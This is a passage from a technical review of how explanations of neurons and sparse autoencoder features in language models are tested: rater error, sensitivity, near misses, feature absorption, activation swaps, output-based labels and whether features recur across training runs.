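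The second way is to allow for raters' mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), measured an error rate of about 13% on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. If a concept appears in one image in a hundred, a single rater who judges 100 images will on average say "yes" to 0.9 images that contain it and 13 that don't. Under Bayes' rule, one "yes" therefore raises the probability that the concept is present from 1% to only 6%, two raise it to 31%, and three to 75%. The image-text model's guess for each image can replace the 1% as a better starting point.

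According to *Beyond Top Activations*, importance sampling reduces the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian method reduces the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they reduce the total number of ratings by a factor of about 40. Both methods rely partly on another model's output, so if the image-text model doesn't recognize a concept, the sample may include too few images of it.

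The 2025 version used these methods to compare five ways of writing labels, on 100 neurons from each of two image models. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted-sum method, restricted to a single concept, did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods in which language models write detailed descriptions averaged 0.12. The researchers suggest that these descriptions were too specific because they came from the top images, while the best method was fitted to the whole range of activations. Even 0.19 is low, partly because raters make errors and partly because a yes-or-no label can't reproduce differences in how strongly a neuron is active.

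### Does the unit respond to similar text?

A poor score can mean that the label is badly worded or that the unit has no describable pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scoring a feature through a label makes these two causes hard to separate. One alternative is to test the unit without a label, using new text that resembles its activating passages.

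Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, do this for SAE features. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 15 activating passages from 2 million tokens. Ten are the top passages, and the other five are a random draw that favors high activations.
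2. Cut each passage to ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
3. Give the passages to a language model, without a label, and have it write ten similar texts.
4. Run the new texts through the original model and count how many activate the feature.

The label was deliberately left out. In early trials, adding an automatically written label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many of the labels were too general.

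The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they activated on at most half of the texts that should have activated them. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Ten texts give only a rough estimate for any one feature. A feature that would activate on 80% of all such texts has a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than they scored. The same feature has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring 0.2 or less, so chance can't explain many of the 23.

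To check whether the language model had written unsuitable texts, the researchers had people compare 102 texts with activating passages without telling them where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

People could still have missed the property that matters, such as a spelling pattern. So a failure can mean that the feature has gaps or that its true trigger is narrower than people noticed. In both cases, the label a person would naturally write has low precision.

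Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of smaller SAEs, including one designed to avoid problems with size.

These averages cover only common features that need little context. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages and features that were often inactive on their own shortened passages. These exclusions removed 79% of the features sampled from the largest SAE, so the test provides little evidence about rare features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests rare features by measuring how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it, then subtracting how often the feature is active on a paraphrase of some other text. Without the subtraction, a feature that was active on everything would get a perfect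 score.

### Near misses

Random text is a weak test of precision because it seldom resembles the passages that activate a unit. For EleutherAI's detection score, a language model reads a label and judges which passages activate the feature, from a set of 50 activating passages and 20 random ones. The label "the word 'stop'" would probably get a perfect score for the "don't stop" feature, because all 50 activating passages contain "stop" and the 20 random ones are unlikely to.

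A *near-miss negative* is an input that closely resembles the activating ones but leaves the unit inactive. One can look for near misses by changing one part of an activating passage at a time:

| Test phrase | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "please stop" | whether a negative word has to come first |
| "can't stop" | whether other negative words work |
| "do not stop" | whether the contraction matters |
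| "don't ever stop" | whether the two words have to be adjacent |
| "don't quit" | whether a synonym of "stop" works |

The researcher has to test each phrase with several surrounding sentences and measure the activation rather than assume that the unit is inactive. The label should be broader if the unit is active on "can't stop", and it should exclude "please stop" if the unit is inactive on that phrase.

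EleutherAI also proposes taking test passages from neighboring features, those with similar output directions. This can produce comparisons nobody would have thought of. But neighboring features can be active on the same passage, and EleutherAI's first attempt did not fully account for this.

A test set full of near misses doesn't measure precision in ordinary text. Suppose a unit activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and a corpus contains "stop" 10,000 times, 500 of them after one of those words. The label "the word 'stop'" has a precision of 5% in that corpus. In a test with 50 activating passages and 50 near misses, all containing "stop", its precision would be 50%. Near misses help find where a label fails, but estimating how often it fails requires the frequency of each kind of passage.

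### Exceptions caused by absorption

Some exceptions are hard to guess because they come from how SAEs learn. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letters of words in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 of one SAE seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell that word. Feature 1085, which responded to forms of "short", was active instead.

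Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. It happens because training penalizes the total activation of an SAE's features. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE can reproduce this sum exactly with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It can also reproduce it exactly with a single feature that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The single feature has a lower penalty, so training favors switching off the general feature whenever the specific one is active.

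The researchers confirmed this in a small artificial example with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only with another, more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature did not activate when the specific one was present.

The researchers also checked that feature 1085 carried the information about the letter. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as feature 6510's did, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer "S". After they removed the part of its direction that pointed toward "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

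Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and changing the SAE's size or the strength of its penalty did not eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a feature that is active on 95% of words that start with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. The label "starts with S" then has a precision of 95%. Its recall on the top passages would be 100%, because the word that activates the feature in each passage starts with S.

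Kim and colleagues report a similar case in an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13143 was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Feature 13256 was active on "state". Each feature's label looked accurate, and the exception for "state" became clear only when one of the three researchers in the study read the two features' passages side by side. Kim and colleagues call this *incoherent splitting*, because the boundary between the two features is arbitrary.

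The researcher saw only a few passages for each feature, so the claim that "state" is the only exception needs testing on many other "sta" words. If the claim holds, the label "words that begin with 'sta', except 'state'" is odd but accurate.

The three researchers put between 18 and 57 features in this category. Absorption could be more common, because by default the system only offered pairs of features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. Feature 1085 in the earlier example had a similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", so the system might never have offered a comparable pair.

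### What experts did with scores and agreement

DECODE gave its users labels for every feature from each of three language models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label had three scores: EleutherAI's detection score, a score for whether a model could tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones, and a score for text similarity between the label and passages. The system also grouped phrases on which the labels agreed.

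The three researchers made little use of the scores. One ignored them because they seemed to reflect how ambiguous the passages were, not how accurate the label was. Another reported that they had little influence. The third used them to confirm labels that already seemed good. Low scores sometimes prompted this researcher to take a second look, but the original judgment always stood.

Their caution was reasonable. Kim and colleagues compared the judgments with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the paper's authors labeled with help from a language model. Rules based only on the system's default thresholds, including one for the average score, correctly classified just 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern, and classified 58% of them as well explained. A classifier had extended the three researchers' judgments from a small number of hand-checked features to the whole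 SAE. The results correctly classified 67% to 87% of the features with no coherent pattern, but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the rules. The reference set reflects one person's understanding of the categories, so these figures measure agreement with that person.

Agreement among the labeling models had much more influence. All three researchers relied on it to understand what a feature meant, and the order in which they read the evidence made a difference. One researcher found no theme in the passages for feature 582, then tried the models' shared phrase, "careful examination of records", and rejected it because several passages did not fit. Another researcher read the shared phrases first. For feature 10361 the phrase was "missing", and this researcher rejected it after finding few matches in the passages, then accepted it after noticing paraphrases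 such as "citation omitted". The same researcher reversed two other judgments in this way. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first piece of information, and recommend reading the passages before the labels. The two researchers who did so had no such reversals, though three people are too few to establish the effect.

Combining three researchers' results gave a clearer improvement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference set, the individual results scored 0.37 to 0.41, and the combined results scored 0.62. Most of the gain came from checking more features by hand instead of with the classifier, and a smaller part came from majority votes.

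Several models may agree on a wrong label because they are given similar evidence. If three models are given only passages that activate feature 13143, all three could reasonably answer "words that begin with 'sta'". The passages don't show that "state" is an exception, because it never appears among the activating tokens.

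## Testing what the unit does and whether the finding recurs

A label with high precision and recall describes when a unit is active, but not whether the model uses the activation. Suppose a neuron is active only on French text. Later layers may rely on it to predict French words, or they may barely read the channels it writes to. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish information that a unit encodes from information that the model uses. This matters when editing models, because changing a neuron the model doesn't use won't change the model's behavior.

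To find out, a researcher changes the activation while the model runs and measures the effect on the output. Replacing an activation $a$ with a value $c$ adds

$$(c-a)\,v$$

to the residual stream, where $v$ is what the unit writes when its activation is 1. For a neuron, $v$ is its list of output weights. For a channel, $v$ is 1 in that channel and 0 elsewhere. The common methods differ in the choice of $c$, and each needs a control:

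| Method | Replacement value $c$ | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | 0 | random units with a change of the same size; unrelated text |
| Ablation to the average | the unit's average on comparable tokens | random units with a change of the same size; unrelated text |
| Swapping | the unit's activation on another input | a swap from an input that differs only in something irrelevant |
| Raising | a fixed high value | random units, raised until the output changes equally |

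A large enough change in any direction disrupts a model, so the control has to match the size of the change as well as the number of units. Testing on unrelated text matters because a unit will also seem necessary for French if changing it disrupts the model on all text.

### Why zeroing a near-constant channel breaks the model

Zeroing a unit removes both its average and its variation, but only the variation can carry information about the text. Massive activations vary very little relative to their average, which is why zeroing them ruins a model while replacing them with their averages does not. Zeroing the largest one in LLaMA2-13B changes it by about 87 standard deviations.

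As a control, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* zeroed an equal number of ordinary activations, which did not hurt performance. This control matches the number of changes but not their size, since a median activation is thousands of times smaller than a massive one. The test that replaced massive activations with their averages is better evidence that their values act as constants. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* made this test stricter by computing the averages on one text collection and testing the models on three others. It also used separate averages for first tokens and later ones.

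Averaging over all tokens would not work. Channel A in the earlier invented example is 400 on first tokens but averages 0.4 overall, so replacing it with its overall average is almost the same as zeroing it. Delisle and Tan show how much this matters in real models. They studied the *first principal component* (PC1), the direction along which a layer's activation vectors vary most. In models with massive activations, PC1 mostly reflects those values. They replaced each token's component along PC1 with an average and measured the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct next token.

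| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average at the same position | Random direction, overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 3.01 |

In Llama, using the overall average lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 7% to 1%, while using the average at the same position does no measurable harm. In Qwen, even using the position average does a lot of damage, probably because some of its massive activations fall on later tokens whose positions vary between texts. The random direction is a weak control because the vectors vary far less along it than along PC1.

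Roh and colleagues found that zeroing channels in Gemma 2 reduced accuracy. This result needs the same caution, because zeroing a channel can show that a model depends on it without showing that the channel carries a concept.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

A swap replaces a unit's activation with one that the model produced on another input, so the new value is at least realistic for that unit. Huang and colleagues use the example prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with 2024. They would run the model on the same prompt with 2000 instead of 2023, record a neuron's activation, and insert it while the model processes the original prompt. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001.

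They applied this test to GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had labeled. They chose labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons under study and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. They selected the neurons at random, by the GPT-4 score of the relevant label, or by how well their activations picked out the relevant tokens.

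On most tasks, neurons selected by label did about as well as random neurons. Neurons selected by labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than neurons selected by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the relevant tokens produced 80% of the total effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

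The labels therefore failed to identify the neurons that mattered, although such neurons existed. Selection by activation had an advantage, however, because it used the test inputs. The test can also miss small effects, since a neuron that made the right answer slightly more likely in thousands of sentences would score zero if it never changed the model's top choice.

Delisle and Tan add a useful control in a test of subject-verb agreement. The model has to choose between "is" and "are", and they copy in the activations of five SAE features from a sentence whose subject has the other number. For the control, they copy the same features from a sentence where only a noun other than the subject has changed. They count the swap as a success only if the first copy changes the model's choice and the second doesn't. In their main test, swapping random features never succeeded.

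### A neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues started from a property and searched for neurons that matched it, which gave better evidence that models use single neurons. They averaged each neuron's activation over whole texts and trained simple classifiers to recognize the language, the programming language or the source. Some neurons were rarely active outside one context. The researchers then set each of these neurons to zero on every token and compared the loss across contexts.

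Zeroing a French neuron in a 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French by 8% on average. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. Other contexts were nearly unaffected, so the damage was mostly limited to French.

The smaller effect in the larger model doesn't make "French" a worse label. The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons (about 524,000, compared with 12,000), and the effect is one-fortieth as large. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but one neuron among half a million would likely matter less. Other neurons may also perform part of the same function.

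The activations of such neurons suggest what they are for. For example, one activates on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages, which could help the model distinguish uses of a word that many languages share.

These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. Average loss reflects effects too small to change an answer, and Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons by measured activations rather than automatically written labels.

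### Labels drawn from the output

A label can also describe what a unit does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on phrases about bidding and competition but raises the probability of the word "war". It seems to promote phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war", so someone who increased the feature's activation expecting text about auctions would be surprised.

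Two proposed methods label a feature by its effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's output direction by the matrix the model uses to score the tokens in its vocabulary, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. The second raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a label.

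To test the labels, researchers raised each feature's activation while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think that". They did the same with two random features, and set the activations so that every feature changed the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount. A judge model then read the label and chose which of the three sets of text it described, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. In a separate input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five that didn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the sentences that fit.

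The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the output test:

| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 SAE features | Llama 3.1 SAE features | Llama 3.1 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top passages | 57 / 49 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| Vocabulary scores | 50 / 57 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
| Changes after raising the unit | 45 / 55 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three together | 67 / 65 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |

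The SAE features in the table come from the residual stream. For neurons, labels from top passages passed 86% of the input tests but did only slightly better than guessing on the output test, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result. Output-based labels aren't always better, since for Llama's SAE features, labels from top passages did as well on the output test as either alternative. The input test is lenient, because a label can pass it with poor precision or recall.

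Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from top passages with labels from vocabulary scores for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the label from vocabulary scores was a more general version of the label from top passages, and for another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

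Output-based labels can also help find activating inputs that a corpus misses. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that had appeared dead and wrote about 1,600 prompts for each, based on its output tokens. This activated 62% of the features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in feed-forward outputs. For most of the activated features, a start marker and one token were enough. With so many prompts, random tokens might have activated some of these features too.

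Looking at which output tokens a unit makes more likely can correct a label, even one that fits every top passage. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons active on sentence-ending punctuation raised the probability of capitalized words such as "However", but also of "amazon" and "wordpress", so they may also help the model write web addresses. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that vocabulary-based labels may fail on features that words don't easily describe, such as those for position, so such labels are unlikely to help much with massive activations.

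### Labels drawn from the weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from a neuron's weights, so they don't depend on a corpus to find its different meanings. Their method looks for a direction $v$ that is close to the neuron's weight vector $w$ and has a strong effect on only a few vocabulary tokens. It minimizes

$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w,v)$$

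where $z$ lists the scores that $v$ gives to all tokens in the vocabulary. High kurtosis means that a few scores are extreme, and the last two terms keep $v$ close to $w$. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. The paper calls the results "vocabulary channels", but they are directions, not channels in the sense used here.

To check the directions, the researchers removed them one at a time from a neuron's input weights and measured its activation on its top 1,000 examples. Removing the direction that best matched a token's vector brought the activation close to zero, while removing another direction changed it little. The first result is partly due to the selection method, which favors a direction that contributes a lot to the activation. The second is more informative because it suggests that the directions affect different inputs.

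They also had a judge model compare these weight-based labels with labels from an elaborate method based on top activations, for 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On examples ranked 100th to 500th, the weight-based labels won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. Against labels that combined top passages with vocabulary scores, the weight-based labels nearly tied on the top 100 examples and did better on lower-ranked ones. Weights therefore seem most useful for describing activations below the top of the range. The labels still depend partly on a corpus, because the language model that wrote them was also given passages that matched each direction.

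### Finding the feature again in a second training run

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it again with a different seed can produce different features. If a feature doesn't reappear, its label may depend on the particular training run. The same test is much harder for channels and neurons because it requires retraining the model itself. When McClendon and colleagues retrained Pythia-410m, the largest channels were different each time.

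Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They did this once using the weights that activate each feature and once using the direction it writes. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. In a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. Across nine training runs, about 35% of features appeared in only one run.

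A good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur. One feature's label, about abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, scored 0.87 on detection, but the feature's closest partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, features that recurred had labels with higher scores. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that 21% of its features recurred across three seeds, so it advises against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

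Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that fail to recur tend to span the same low-dimensional spaces in different runs, so they aren't necessarily noise. Two maps of a city could likewise use differently rotated grids and still cover the same streets. The researchers also found that unstable features have little effect individually, while stable ones carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. The most important features may therefore be the most likely to recur.

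### When the most important features are the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan found the opposite for the most important features. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, usually with five seeds, and ranked features by how much the model's loss increased when each one was set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Four other models gave similar results. Across all features, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation, so the result doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' general finding.

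The cause is the first principal component (PC1), which accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in these models' middle layers. An SAE can reproduce this component with one feature that points along it, or with several features that mostly point in other directions, where they cancel out.

Suppose the component along PC1 has size 100 and the SAE reproduces it with two features. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with PC1 and an activation of 250, so together they add $2 \times 250 \times 0.2 = 100$ along PC1. Each also adds about 245 perpendicular to PC1, but in opposite directions, so these parts cancel. Removing one feature leaves an error of 250, because nothing cancels the other's perpendicular part, while removing both leaves an error of only 100. Each feature therefore seems more important than the component they represent together. Another training run can learn features with a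 different perpendicular direction and reproduce the component just as well.

Delisle and Tan call such features *tiles*. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. To check the explanation, they removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. In four models, loss rose by 88% to 100% of the original increase, even though the reconstruction of PC1 was intact.

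Removing PC1 largely restores recurrence. Delisle and Tan subtracted it from the activations, trained the SAE on what remained, and added PC1 back before passing the result to the model. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 6% to 99.5%.

An existing SAE can be used without retraining by leaving out every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes no more than 4% of features, and 77.5% to 96% of the 50 most important remaining features recur. Penalizing total activation during training also works, because the two tiles in the example need a total activation of 500, compared with 100 for a single aligned feature. In GPT-2, this penalty raised recurrence among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%.

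The corrected rankings also contain more useful features. In Pythia-1.4B, features from the original top 50 never succeeded in the subject-verb test, while those from the top 50 that excludes PC1-aligned features succeeded 32% of the time. The success rate rose less in GPT-2 (from 0% to 9%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (from 0% to 4%). It stayed at about 65% in Gemma-2-2B, whose top features already recurred.

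Removing PC1 before training improved the labels for the top features in most of the affected models. One label score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B, where 0.5 is chance, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. Many of Llama's tiles are active almost only on the start marker, so they may be easy to label even though they rarely recur.

The correction mainly affects the top-ranked features. Across all features, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, with or without PC1. The problem also depends on the layer and the training method. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred without any correction. For SAEs with the older design, which penalizes total activation directly, at least 95% of the top 50 features recurred in all eight models tested.

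PC1 also distorts the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The variance outside PC1 is only about 0.11% of the total, so missing a third of it barely changes the overall score.

### Dropping first tokens doesn't always help

In GPT-2, excluding first tokens when ranking the features raised recurrence in the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. This works when the massive activations are mainly on the first token. They are in Llama-3.1-8B, where dropping first tokens leaves PC1 with 3% of the variance, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 still has 99.7%.

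The result also depends on the start marker. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without one, dropping first tokens lowered PC1's share only from 98% to 91%. Massive activations on other tokens could explain this, since Oh and colleagues found them on the first period in Mistral-7B when the marker was missing.

In Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share fell from 77% to 67% when position zero was excluded, and to 15% when special tokens were excluded as well. The start marker may not always have been at position zero in the stored data, as happens when a program puts padding before the text. It is safer to exclude the marker by identity than by position before measuring PC1's share again.

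### Rankings by size and by importance

Units with massive activations rank first by size, and they also tend to rank high by the damage done when they are zeroed, because zeroing a large value makes a large change. Agreement between the two rankings is therefore weak evidence that the top units carry concepts. This applies to Roh and colleagues' score, which is based on average size and identified most of the channels that did the most damage when zeroed.

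Replacing each feature with its overall average doesn't solve the problem. When Delisle and Tan ranked features this way in GPT-2, only 4% of the top 50 recurred, probably because many features are active on few tokens and so have averages close to zero. When they instead replaced each positive activation with another positive activation of the same feature, recurrence in the top 50 rose to 83% in GPT-2 but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

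Before interpreting a ranking, a researcher can measure how much of the layer's variance lies along PC1. If the share is high, it makes sense to rank the units again without PC1 and compare the two lists. Units that appear only on the first list may rank high because of a near-constant value or a cancellation that differs between training runs. For SAE features, a second training run can help distinguish these two causes. For a channel, the researcher can replace its value with the average on comparable tokens and check whether the model still works.
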